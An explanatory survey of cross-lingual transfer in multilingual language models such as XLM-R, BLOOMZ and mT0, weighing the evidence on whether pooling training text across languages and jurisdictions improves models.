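# Cross-lingual generalisation in language models and the value of pooling training data across languages

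## What multilingual models are and how transfer between languages is measured

A multilingual model is a language model trained on text in several languages, with one set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) shared by all of them. Training on text in one language often makes the model better at another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer, but it can also make the model worse at another, which they call interference. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) reported both effects in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, which describes XLM-R, a model trained on a hundred languages. Researchers have argued about the size of each effect since.

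Suppose Finland has a large collection of Finnish text, Greece has a large collection of Greek text, and they pool the two to train one model. Would that model be better at Finnish than one Finland could train alone, and better at Greek than one Greece could train alone? Experiments can answer this, but researchers must first define "better" and decide what each country would have done without pooling. Published studies make these choices differently, which is one reason their conclusions seem to conflict.

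### How a model learns from text

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, most current models go through billions of tokens and at every position assign a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that came next.

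A model's size is its number of parameters, which limits how much it can store. In a multilingual model, all the languages share that capacity. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training the same model on twice as much text takes about twice as much computation.

To see how well pretraining has gone, researchers compute the loss on held-out text, meaning text the model did not train on. For a text of n tokens it is the average

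loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln P(token i | all tokens before it)

and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and so comes to 20 here. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023), a test bed for comparing language models, offers a way to picture that number: the model does as well as one that guesses blindly from a vocabulary of 20 tokens.

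After pretraining, fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters further by training it on a much smaller set of examples, such as maths problems with worked answers.

### Three claims under one name

The claim that training on one language improves others can be about loss, skills or facts, and each needs a different kind of experiment.

Researchers can measure transfer between languages by loss. For example, to test whether adding Greek text to pretraining lowers the loss on Finnish text, they pretrain models from scratch with and without Greek (the source language) and measure the loss on Finnish (the target language). Each comparison needs at least two full pretraining runs, which take a lot of compute, so most such experiments use small models.

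Developers measure transfer by fine-tuning a model on a task in one language and testing it on the same task, or a new one, in another. If the model had no examples of the task in the target language, the result is zero-shot transfer. Conneau and colleagues tested XLM-R this way with English examples, and the developers of BLOOMZ and mT0 later did so with many tasks at once. The effect can be large, and it can be positive or negative. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), fine-tuning on English examples alone raised accuracy on Tamil maths problems from 55.7% to 84.3%. Fine-tuning on English examples of retrieval (finding the relevant text) lowered the Tamil retrieval score from 93.7% to 67.0%, while the English score stayed within three points of its earlier level.

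Measuring whether facts transfer between languages requires a different kind of test. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, give the example of who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, is easy to find on German websites, but websites in other languages hardly mention it, so a model may answer correctly in German and fail on the same question in Korean. Goldman and colleagues built a test from such cases, using Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages. Anyone can run the test on a finished commercial model. However, it assumes that a topic missing from, say, the Korean Wikipedia is also rare in the Korean training text, which nobody outside the developer can check.

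Planting invented facts removes that doubt. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, wrote 2,048 of them (a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles) and inserted each into the pretraining text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language. They then fitted a line,

accuracy in A = α + β_A · (exposures in A) + β_B · (exposures in B)

and took the ratio β_B/β_A as the worth of a foreign exposure. At 100% it makes no difference in which language the model met the fact; at 0% the foreign text was useless for that purpose. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a lighter version, which teaches a finished model about invented people by fine-tuning in one language and then asks about them in another. That shows how facts carry over from fine-tuning, which need not match what happens in pretraining.

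One of the three claims can hold when another largely fails. Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic model, with 360 million parameters, had slightly lower perplexity than models trained on either half of its text alone, so there was some transfer in loss. But seeing a fact in the other language was only 0.9% as effective as seeing it in the same language, so the model needed about 110 exposures in the other language to match one in the same language. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. If Finland pooled its data because this lowered the loss on Finnish, the resulting model could still recall very little of the Greek archives in Finnish.

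### A gain compared with what

Every claim of a gain compares the multilingual model with some other model, the baseline. Three baselines are common.

With *addition*, the developers keep all their native text and add foreign text, which makes training more expensive. The baseline is a model of the same size trained only on the native text.

With *displacement*, developers fix the training budget, so each token from another language replaces one from the target language. The baseline is a model trained with the same budget on the target language alone.

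The remaining comparison is between one *joint model and separate models* of the same size, one per language. For Finnish, this is the same as the addition comparison, because the separate Finnish model also trains on all the Finnish text. The joint model is also compared with a separate Greek model on Greek. Although each model is the same size, the two separate models together have twice as many parameters as the joint one.

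Some invented figures show how much hangs on the choice. All the models below have the same size and the same tokeniser.

| Model | Text it read | Loss on Finnish | Loss on Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish only | 10 billion tokens of Finnish | 3.00 | – |
| Greek only | 10 billion tokens of Greek | – | 2.70 |
| Joint | both of the above | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Finnish only, longer | 20 billion tokens of Finnish | 2.80 | – |

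Pooling helps Finland when measured by addition (2.90 against 3.00) but hurts it when measured by displacement, because the same computing budget spent on Finnish alone would have reached 2.80. Greece finds that its language does worse in the joint model than in its own separate one. All of these results are correct. Which row Finland should look at depends on whether it could collect another 10 billion tokens of Finnish. If it could not, a longer run would repeat the same text, and Finland could not build the model that reaches 2.80.

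In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) compared adding English to the training data with replacing other languages with English, using 30 languages and models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the share of English, the average loss on the other languages stayed fairly flat up to about 40% English and then got worse. When they held the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, they saw no such harm, even at 60% English. The second result is evidence against interference, but it gives less support for transfer, because the average loss on the other languages barely changed even with 135 billion tokens of English added.

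Multilingual models tend to look worse than single-language models when text in other languages displaces text in the language being tested. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) compares joint models for six languages with single-language models at equal compute, and the joint models do worse because they are trained on less text in each language. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) holds the amount of further training data equal and also finds that multilingual models generally trail single-language models of the same size. Neither result shows that training on the other languages was itself harmful.

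Separate models can outperform a joint model even when the joint model is trained on just as much text in each language. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) made an artificial second language by copying English and giving the copy its own tokens. They trained a joint model on 1.2 billion tokens, split evenly between the original and the copy, and it reached a perplexity of 26.1 on each. A single-language model trained on just one half reached 25.3. Two separate models would therefore have been better than the joint one for the same total training compute, even though the two languages had identical grammar and meaning.

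Schäfer and colleagues measure the size of such differences with token efficiency, which is the number of tokens a single-language model would need to match the joint model, divided by the number of tokens in that language the joint model was trained on. A value above 1 means the other language helped, and a value below 1 means it hurt. Token efficiency was 0.89 with an even split. With a 90/10 split, it was 1.00 for the dominant copy and 2.08 for the rarer one, roughly equivalent to doubling the rarer copy's text. A related measure, the native-token equivalent, is the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect as the foreign text.

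The meaning of a transfer score also depends on the baseline used to set its zero point. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) train a single-language model on d tokens, then count the total tokens, T, that a model trained half on each of two languages needs to reach the same loss. Their score is (2d − T)/d. It is zero when T = 2d, because the bilingual model then needs as much target-language text as the single-language model. For a country short of native text, zero therefore means that adding the second language had no effect. But the bilingual model trained on twice as many tokens in total, so a country concerned with computing costs would have spent twice as much for the same result, and would break even only at a score of 1.

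The first two baselines have counterparts in fine-tuning. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) distinguish substitution, where examples in other languages replace some of the English ones, from augmentation, where they are added to the English ones. They point out that substitution results are hard to interpret, because a fall in English accuracy could mean either that the model ran short of capacity or just that it had fewer English examples. In their 220 fine-tuning runs, they kept the number of examples per language fixed and added translations of the same problems, so the extra data contained no new problems. Adding one language to English raised accuracy even in languages left out of the training mix, by a median of 1.6% on maths and 3.38% on API calling (writing correct commands to other software).

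### Why a loss in Finnish does not compare with a loss in Greek

Loss is an average per token, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokeniser. The lower loss for Greek than for Finnish in the invented table therefore does not show that the models are better at Greek.

Suppose a model's negative log probabilities for the tokens of a sentence add up to 60 in each of two languages. If the tokeniser splits one version into 20 tokens and the other into 30, the loss per token is 3.0 in the first language and 2.0 in the second. The model then appears to predict the second language better, only because the text is split into more tokens.

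*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tests how much this matters, using 50 small models in ten languages with five vocabulary sizes, all trained on translations of the same text. The ranking by loss per token closely followed the token count (rank correlation −0.93), with more tokens giving a better apparent score. Loss summed over whole sentences had no significant relation to the token count.

The obvious fix is to divide by a unit of the text itself. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces that idea to Claude Shannon, who measured English in bits per letter in 1951. The usual measure today is bits per byte, where a byte is the unit computers use to store characters. It works well for comparing models with different tokenisers on the same text. It fails across languages because a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one, so the Khmer average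 comes out lower for the same content. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore uses bits per byte within each language and adds bits per sentence on translated text to compare across languages.

Even within one language, pooling can make perplexity scores misleading, because a joint model usually comes with a joint tokeniser. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (Pulipaka, 2026) compares separate models for Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam with one model trained on all four. On Telugu, the joint model had better perplexity (39.70 against 42.34) but worse bits per byte (0.409 against 0.373), because its tokeniser split the text into more tokens, each of which was easier to predict. Which model looks better can therefore depend on whether performance is measured per token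 or per byte. The experiment is not evidence against pooling, because the joint training run broke down partway.

Even a sound measure of loss may miss part of the benefit. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens of Arabic, either repeating it or adding English. Adding English did not help at 150 million parameters. In larger models it was worth two to three times the Arabic text when measured by loss, and two to thirteen times when measured by a school science test translated into Arabic. Jeha and colleagues suggest that English supplied knowledge that loss on ordinary Arabic text does not capture. This seems to conflict with Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts barely transfer between languages. But a multiple-choice science test depends on recall, reasoning and general command of the language, so we can't tell from a better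 score which of these improved.

### Languages and jurisdictions

All these experiments measure transfer between languages, but pooling agreements are between jurisdictions, meaning territories with their own data law. Languages do not follow jurisdictional boundaries. Spanish is an official language in 20 member states of the United Nations, and according to Instituto Cervantes' *El español* (2025), one native speaker in ten lives in a country that is not Spanish-speaking. English is just as scattered. A single jurisdiction can also have several languages, as in India, whose constitution recognises 22 scheduled languages, and Switzerland, which has four national languages.

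If Mexico and Spain pooled their Spanish text, they would not need cross-lingual transfer, because each would have more text in its own language, some of it in another variety. Their difficulty would be legal, since laws on moving training data across borders apply whatever language the data is in. A Swiss project that combined German and French text from Swiss archives would not need to move data across a border, but the benefit of pooling would depend on whether training on German improves a model's French.

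Finland and Greece would have both problems, but even their case is less simple than it looked. Swedish is also a national language of Finland, so a Finnish archive may already hold two languages, and much of the world's Greek text falls under the law of Cyprus or other countries where Greek speakers live and publish.

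## XLM-R, one model trained on a hundred languages

The modern evidence on mixing languages starts with XLM-R, which Conneau and colleagues, a group mostly at Facebook AI, released in 2019. They also published smaller experiments in which they added languages, enlarged the model or changed the mix of text. They found large gains for languages with little text, but performance fell when they added too many languages to a model of fixed size, which they called "the curse of multilinguality", a name researchers still use.

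### The design

XLM-R learned by filling in blanks using the text on both sides, whereas most current models learn by predicting the next token. *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (Lample and Conneau, 2019), the paper on XLM-R's predecessor, XLM, describes the method. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. Of these, it replaces 80% with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model then has to predict the original tokens.

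Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R without parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) and did not label passages by language. The model had to learn any connection between Finnish and Greek from ordinary text in each language.

That text came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. Conneau and colleagues sorted the pages by language with an automatic classifier, then filtered them with a small language model for each language. They used one snapshot of the web for English and twelve for every other language, which narrowed the gap between English and the rest. This produced about 2.5 terabytes of text in 100 languages. In *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling*, Goyal, Du and colleagues (2021) give the size of the text as 167 billion tokens and the length of the training run as about 6 trillion, so the model went through the text about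 36 times on average.

XLM-R comes in two versions, with 270 million and 550 million parameters. Both have a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, and each token needs its own row of parameters. Multiplying the number of tokens by the row length puts the vocabulary at about 70% of the smaller model's parameters and nearly half of the larger model's.

### Fine-tuning in English, testing in fourteen other languages

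The main test was XNLI, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" implies "You can leave". Random guessing gets a third of the answers right.

Crowdworkers wrote 7,500 pairs in English, and professional translators put them into fourteen other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. Each translated pair kept the answer from the English original. Two bilingual annotators who had no training for the task later checked samples and agreed with the official answer on 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, so translation seems to have made few of the answers wrong. Because every language has the same items, scores are comparable between languages, but the test contains nothing particular to Swahili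 or Urdu speakers, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

For the zero-shot test, developers attach a small classifier to the pretrained model, fine-tune both on English pairs and test the result in all fifteen languages. Conneau and colleagues used a few examples from the other languages to choose which saved version of the model to keep, and they concede that the test is therefore not fully zero-shot.

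| Model | Pretraining text | Parameters | English | Swahili | Urdu | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Wikipedia | 172M | 82.1% | 50.4% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| XLM-100 | Wikipedia | 570M | 83.2% | 58.2% | 62.4% | 70.7% |
| XLM-R, smaller | CommonCrawl | 270M | 85.8% | 66.5% | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| XLM-R, larger | CommonCrawl | 550M | 89.1% | 73.9% | 73.8% | 80.9% |

The larger XLM-R averaged 14.6 points more than mBERT, Google's earlier model for about a hundred languages. It scored 15.7 points higher in Swahili and 11.4 higher in Urdu than XLM-100, the hundred-language version of XLM. XLM-R still did much better in English than in the other fourteen languages, where it averaged 80.3%.

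Transfer between two languages can also work better in one direction than the other. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained the smaller XLM-R and trained simple classifiers on its output, using each of the fifteen languages in turn as the source. For twelve of the fourteen non-English sources, the classifier did at least as well on English as on the source language. Swahili and Arabic were the hardest to transfer into but worked reasonably well as sources. Languages pooled in training may therefore not benefit equally from each other.

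### More transfer, or just more Swahili?

Most of XLM-R's 15.7-point gain on Swahili may have come from training on more Swahili text rather than from training on other languages. XLM-100 was also trained on a hundred languages, and it was slightly larger than XLM-R. The biggest change was in the training text, since CommonCrawl had on average about a hundred times as much text in low-resource languages as Wikipedia.

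The best evidence for this comes from single-language models, which had no other language to learn from. Conneau and colleagues trained these models on either Wikipedia or CommonCrawl. Moving to CommonCrawl raised the Swahili model's score from 60.1% to 70.8% and the Urdu model's from 57.3% to 65.1%. These gains of 10.7 and 7.8 points are each about two-thirds of XLM-R's gain over XLM-100 in the same language.

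That fraction is only a rough guide, because the single-language models were smaller and had different fine-tuning. Transfer also cannot explain all of the remaining third. Conneau and colleagues found that earlier developers had stopped training too soon. With longer training and other changes to the procedure, they raised an earlier XLM model's score from 71.3% to more than 75%.

Wikipedia alone was too small for some languages. *CCNet* (2019), which describes the filtering method behind XLM-R's text, compares 106 megabytes of Urdu Wikipedia with 2.2 gigabytes of filtered Urdu web pages. An Urdu model pretrained on Wikipedia did about as well as one with no pretraining. Conneau and colleagues say a model of this kind usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text. A country with less than that in its language could not train a useful model alone, so it has little to lose from pooling.

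Training on other languages helped Urdu, especially when there was little Urdu text. A joint model for seven languages, fine-tuned only in English, beat the Urdu-only model by 5.0 points when both were trained on Wikipedia and by 1.8 points when both were trained on CommonCrawl. For Swahili, the joint model's advantage was less than a point in both cases.

### The curse of multilinguality

In Lample and Conneau's earlier experiments with Nepali, which had only about 100,000 sentences on Wikipedia, a related language helped more than a distant one. A model trained on Nepali alone had a perplexity of 157.2. Adding English brought it down to 140.1, adding Hindi to 115.6, and adding both to 109.3. Hindi shares an ancestor and a script with Nepali, and had about six times as much text.

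Conneau and colleagues asked how long such gains last as more languages are added. They trained models of a fixed size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages, always including the same seven: English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially for Swahili and Urdu. After that, accuracy fell for both high-resource and low-resource languages. Average accuracy on XNLI was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

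*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* calls this the curse of multilinguality and attributes it to dilution, in which each new language leaves less of the model's capacity for the rest. The benefit of transfer between languages outweighs dilution at first, but not once the model covers enough languages.

Displacement could also explain part of the fall, because each language's share of the training batches shrank as the list grew. To test the capacity explanation, Conneau and colleagues widened the model as they added languages, representing each token inside it with 768 numbers for 7 languages, 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider model for 30 languages matched the original one for 7, which suggests that capacity was part of the problem. The one for 100 languages still fell short. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000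 tokens for all three.

If the layers kept their proportions, the three models had roughly 200, 280 and 360 million parameters, so the 30-language model needed about 40% more parameters to match the 7-language model. A 7-language model would probably have improved too with the extra parameters.

Goyal and colleagues later trained much larger versions of XLM-R, with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters. The average on XNLI rose from 80.9% to 82.3% and then to 83.1%. English is a useful check because it has the most to lose from sharing a model with other languages. On five English tasks, the original XLM-R averaged 91.9, a point below the 92.9 of RoBERTa, a similar model trained only on English. The two larger versions averaged 93.0 and 93.2, slightly above RoBERTa.

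However, RoBERTa has only 355 million parameters, so a model for a hundred languages needed about ten times as many to match a model for one, at least in English. Goyal and colleagues accept that a larger English-only model might do better still. But their large models were trained on only 0.5 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for XLM-R, and might have improved with more training.

Another response is to share fewer parameters between languages. Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, started from a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained eight separate copies, each on two languages grouped by similarity. The copies had an average perplexity of 12.19 over sixteen languages, compared with 12.97 when they continued training a single joint model for the same total amount of training.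 The two-language copies also beat single-language copies in every language except Swahili, which the grouping method had paired with Vietnamese. Even the single-language copies had benefited from some pooling, because the starting model had been trained on thirty languages.

Conneau and colleagues measured the curse of multilinguality on one task with a few models. Later studies have used scaling laws and thousands of small models.

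### Dividing the training among languages

If training batches followed the amount of text, a model would spend almost no time on small languages. XLM-R's corpus has 55.6 billion tokens of English and 0.141 billion of Welsh, a ratio of about 394 to 1. Developers therefore flatten the distribution. They choose language i for a batch with probability

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

where n_i is the number of sentences in that language and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 1, each language gets training in proportion to its text. When α is 0, all languages get the same amount.

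Conneau and colleagues report using α = 0.3. If we use token counts as a proxy for sentence counts, English then gets 394^0.3, or about 6, times as much training as Welsh. Because English has about 394 times as much text, the model trains on each Welsh sentence about 66 times as often as each English one.

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer say that the reported value is wrong and that the developers of XLM-R used 0.7. Naman Goyal, one of those developers, advised them on the retraining, although his own paper on the larger versions still gives 0.3. With 0.7, English would get about 66 times as much training as Welsh, and small languages would have had a much smaller share of XLM-R's training than its paper suggests.

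Conneau and colleagues varied α in a hundred-language model trained on Wikipedia. Higher values improved results in English and French and worsened them in Swahili and Urdu, while lower values did the opposite, and 0.3 gave the best overall result. Partners in a pool would have to agree on α, since it determines how much training each language gets. The choice would matter a great deal to Wales, whose language has far less text, but hardly at all to Finland and Greece. Finnish and Greek have 6.7 and 4.3 billion tokens in the corpus, and α = 0.3 turns that ratio of 1.6 to 1 into 1.1 to 1.

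### Seven separate models against one joint model

One experiment in the XLM-R paper is close to the choice facing Finland and Greece. Conneau and colleagues trained a separate model for each of seven languages, using up to 60 gigabytes of web text per language, and a joint model on all seven. The models had the same architecture, except that the joint model had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and the separate models had 40,000 each.

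The researchers fine-tuned each separate model on XNLI's training examples in its own language. They fine-tuned one version of the joint model on the English examples only and another on the examples in all the languages.

| Language | Separate models | Joint model, English examples only | Joint model, examples in all languages | Gain of the last over separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.7% | 85.7% | 87.2% | +0.5 |
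| French | 81.2% | 78.6% | 82.5% | +1.3 |
| German | 81.2% | 79.5% | 82.9% | +1.7 |
| Russian | 78.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% | +1.5 |
| Chinese | 79.5% | 74.8% | 80.4% | +0.9 |
| Swahili | 70.8% | 71.2% | 75.7% | +4.9 |
| Urdu | 65.1% | 66.9% | 71.5% | +6.4 |
| Average | 77.5% | 76.2% | 80.0% | +2.5 |

When trained on task examples in English only, the joint model did worse than the separate models on average, and its score in Chinese was 4.7 points lower. With examples in all the languages, it did better in every language, including English, and the gains were largest in Swahili and Urdu. Conneau and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training on a task in several languages can outweigh the dilution of capacity.

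This result is encouraging for a country considering pooling, but hard to interpret. The examples in the other six languages were machine translations of the English ones, so the gain cannot have come from new content. The experiment did not test what would happen if Finland and Greece pooled examples written by their own people, which would give each country material it lacked.

Some of the gain may also be a side effect of how XNLI was made. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned XLM-R on the English examples machine-translated into Finnish, which is not one of XNLI's languages. The model scored 82.4%. An early version of the XLM-R paper had reported the same score for fine-tuning on examples in all the languages, and 80.1% for English examples alone.

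The likely reason is that XNLI's translators translated the two sentences in each pair separately. A word that appears in both English sentences may have two different translations, so the translated sentences share fewer words. Models tend to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other. After fine-tuning on original English, XLM-R answered "implies" for only 27% of the pairs in other languages, but the correct figure was 33%. Fine-tuning on translated text of any kind reduces this error.

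To check, Artetxe and colleagues had Spanish speakers write a new test from scratch. On that test, the advantage of fine-tuning on machine-translated text almost disappeared. XLM-R scored 81.0% after fine-tuning on original English, 81.3% after machine-translated Spanish and 81.1% after machine-translated Finnish.

So the seven-language model's rise from 76.2% to 80.0% probably overstates what the additional languages contributed. Comparing it with the separate models, at 77.5%, is safer because those for languages other than English were also trained on translated examples. XLM-100 provides some independent support for a real gain, since it averaged 74.2% when fine-tuned on translations into each test language separately and 76.9% when fine-tuned on all of them together. But Conneau and colleagues did not report results for the seven-language model fine-tuned on one language's translations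 at a time, so we can't tell how much of its 2.5-point advantage over the separate models came from joint pretraining and how much from joint fine-tuning.

The same paper has one test of pooling with examples that were not translations of each other. The task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in English, Dutch, Spanish and German text. Fine-tuning XLM-R on each language separately gave an average F1 score of 90.24 (F1 combines the share of names found with the share of answers that were right). Fine-tuning it on all four together gave 89.43, and every language scored slightly lower, so pooling brought a small loss for countries that already had examples in their own language. A country with no examples of its own would still have done better with the pool, since fine-tuning on English alone gave only 80.94.

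### What replaced XLM-R

XLM-R is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for a classifier or search system to use but cannot generate text. Developers have largely moved to models that generate text, though they still use encoders to sort and search documents (Marone, Weller and colleagues, *mmBERT*, 2025). For about six years, XLM-R remained the best of the encoders that cover a very large number of languages. The mmBERT model then scored 77.1% on XNLI, compared with 74.6% for the smaller version of XLM-R in the same tests, after training on half as many tokens.

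mmBERT also handles small languages differently. Its developers began with 60 languages, moved to 110, and added more than 1,700 others only in the last 100 billion of roughly 3 trillion tokens. This avoided repeating small collections of text dozens of times, and the developers report that including the new languages in that final stage roughly doubled performance on them.

Newer encoders often cover fewer languages. *EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on European and widely spoken languages. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, was pretrained on 35 languages and then adapted to Catalan and Spanish.

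## BLOOMZ and mT0, and task training in one language

In the XLM-R experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model on one task in English and tested it on the same task in other languages. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual models on many tasks at once, then tested them on kinds of task left out of the fine-tuning. The resulting models, BLOOMZ and mT0, improved at new tasks in other languages even when every fine-tuning example was in English.

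This matters to countries that consider sharing task data (questions with answers, or instructions with good responses) rather than ordinary text. If English examples already provide most of the benefit, Greek ones may add little for Finland.

### Two families of models and three sets of examples

BLOOM is a family of models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters that predict the next token. Its developers pretrained it on about 350 billion tokens in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Google's mT5 models have 300 million to 13 billion parameters. Google pretrained them to fill in blanks in text, on 1 trillion tokens in 101 languages.

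Sutawika and colleagues fine-tuned both families on three sets of examples. Each example combines a dataset item with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary words.

| Set | Language of the items | Language of the prompts | Resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | English | English | BLOOMZ-P3, mT0-P3 |
| xP3 | 46 languages, 39% English | English | BLOOMZ, mT0 |
| xP3mt | the same as xP3 | English, or machine-translated to match the item | BLOOMZ-MT, mT0-MT |

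Sutawika and colleagues made xP3 by adding 30 multilingual datasets and some new kinds of task, such as translation and writing code, to the existing P3 collection. Coverage is thin for the smallest languages. Twi, spoken in Ghana, for example, appears only in translation exercises.

The researchers kept three kinds of task out of all the training sets and used them for testing: choosing the more plausible continuation of a text, working out what a pronoun refers to, and judging whether one sentence implies another (XNLI, the test used for XLM-R). They computed the probability the model gave to each possible answer and counted the most probable one as its choice, so the model did not have to write anything.

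A model that was not trained on a task scores much lower than one that was. BLOOMZ, which was not trained on the XNLI task, averaged 53.0% on it. That is almost 28 points below the larger version of XLM-R, which was trained on the task, although the two averages cover different languages.

### English examples and other languages

Fine-tuning on P3, which is entirely English, improved BLOOM's score on multilingual sentence completion by more than 50% in relative terms. BLOOM had scored close to 50%, the chance level, so the new score was roughly 75%. Fine-tuning on xP3 raised scores on the held-out tasks further. The gain from fine-tuning grew with model size.

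mT0 offers a cleaner test of whether a language needs its own task examples. Its base model had read text in 101 languages, but xP3 covers only 46, so Sutawika and colleagues could test it in languages for which it had text and no tasks. BLOOMZ had neither in those languages, apart from stray text. The table gives both models' accuracy with English prompts.

| Test | Guessing | mT0, text and tasks | mT0, text only | BLOOMZ, text and tasks | BLOOMZ, neither on purpose |
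|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (implication) | 33% | 48.2% | 48.5% | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| XCOPA (completion) | 50% | 81.4% | 72.7% | 72.5% | 54.3% |
| XStoryCloze (completion) | 50% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 81.7% | 61.6% |
| XWinograd (pronouns) | 50% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 60.1% | 56.0% |

On two of the four tests, mT0 did as well in languages without task examples as in languages with them. On XCOPA it did almost nine points worse. BLOOMZ scored 18 points lower on XCOPA and 20 points lower on XStoryCloze in languages that its developers had not meant to include. The columns cover different languages, some of which may be harder than others, but the pattern suggests that lacking task examples in a language hurts a model far less than lacking text in it.

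### Languages that got in by accident

BLOOMZ still scored above chance in those languages. To find out why, Sutawika and colleagues ran a language classifier over a 1% sample of the pretraining text, about 51 million documents. They found 0.006% Thai, 0.03% Greek and 0.54% Japanese, often inside documents labelled as English or as code.

If the sample is typical, BLOOM was trained on about 20 million tokens of Thai and about 100 million of Greek. The Greek figure is not far below the amount of Welsh that XLM-R's developers deliberately included in its training data. So BLOOM's training data did contain Thai and Greek, even though Sutawika and colleagues describe such languages as "never intentionally seen".

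Models sold as English-only have also been trained on text in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that less than 1% of the text in common English training collections is in other languages, but that this still amounts to hundreds of millions of tokens. The more text in a language a model was trained on, the better it did in that language. Some of what looks like transfer from English may therefore be learning from small amounts of text in the target language.

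Stray text does not explain every case. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examines models trained separately on single languages and audits their training text. In the French collection, 0.08% of sampled lines were English, or roughly 1 megabyte of the 1,000-megabyte collection. According to the paper, that is too little to account for the similarities it finds between models in different languages. The Swahili collection was less clean, with 1.54% English.

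BLOOMZ might also have scored well in Thai without understanding any, because in XNLI a sentence and its implication could look more alike than two unrelated sentences. Sutawika and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one sentence of each Thai pair into the other and got averages of 79 for implications, 82 for contradictions and 83 for unrelated pairs. These differences are probably too small to explain the scores, but counting edits is crude and could miss the shared words that Artetxe and colleagues found to affect XLM-R on the same benchmark. I put more weight on XCOPA, where BLOOMZ was only four points above guessing.

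### The language of the instructions

The results so far used English prompts even for items in other languages, but a Greek user would normally write both in Greek. On XNLI, BLOOMZ's accuracy fell from 52.99% with English prompts to 40.40% with prompts that people had translated into the item's language. BLOOMZ-MT, which was fine-tuned partly on machine-translated prompts, did better than BLOOMZ on the human-translated prompts (43.88%) but worse on the English ones (49.01%). The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for the change from BLOOMZ to BLOOMZ-MT, 41.13% to 45.55% on translated prompts and 53.58% to 49.74% on English ones, but they support the same conclusion.

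On the other three tests, machine-translating the prompts lowered BLOOMZ's scores by at most 2.5 points. In Thai and the other languages that were in BLOOM's training data only by accident, it lowered XNLI accuracy from 45.7% to 36.5%, not much better than guessing. Machine-translated prompts are cheap, and a country could produce them without a partner.

### What the English examples taught

These results seem to show that skills learned in English transferred to other languages. A more modest interpretation is that BLOOM had already learned a good deal of languages such as Spanish and Swahili from text in those languages, and that the English examples taught it to respond to prompts.

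BLOOM's scores before fine-tuning fit the modest reading, as they were near chance on every kind of held-out task. Sutawika and colleagues attribute this to using untuned prompts and giving the model no examples. A model that had learned a language well but did not treat a question as something to answer would also score near chance. The final BLOOMZ was also fine-tuned on only 2.1 billion tokens, about 0.6% of the number used to pretrain BLOOM.

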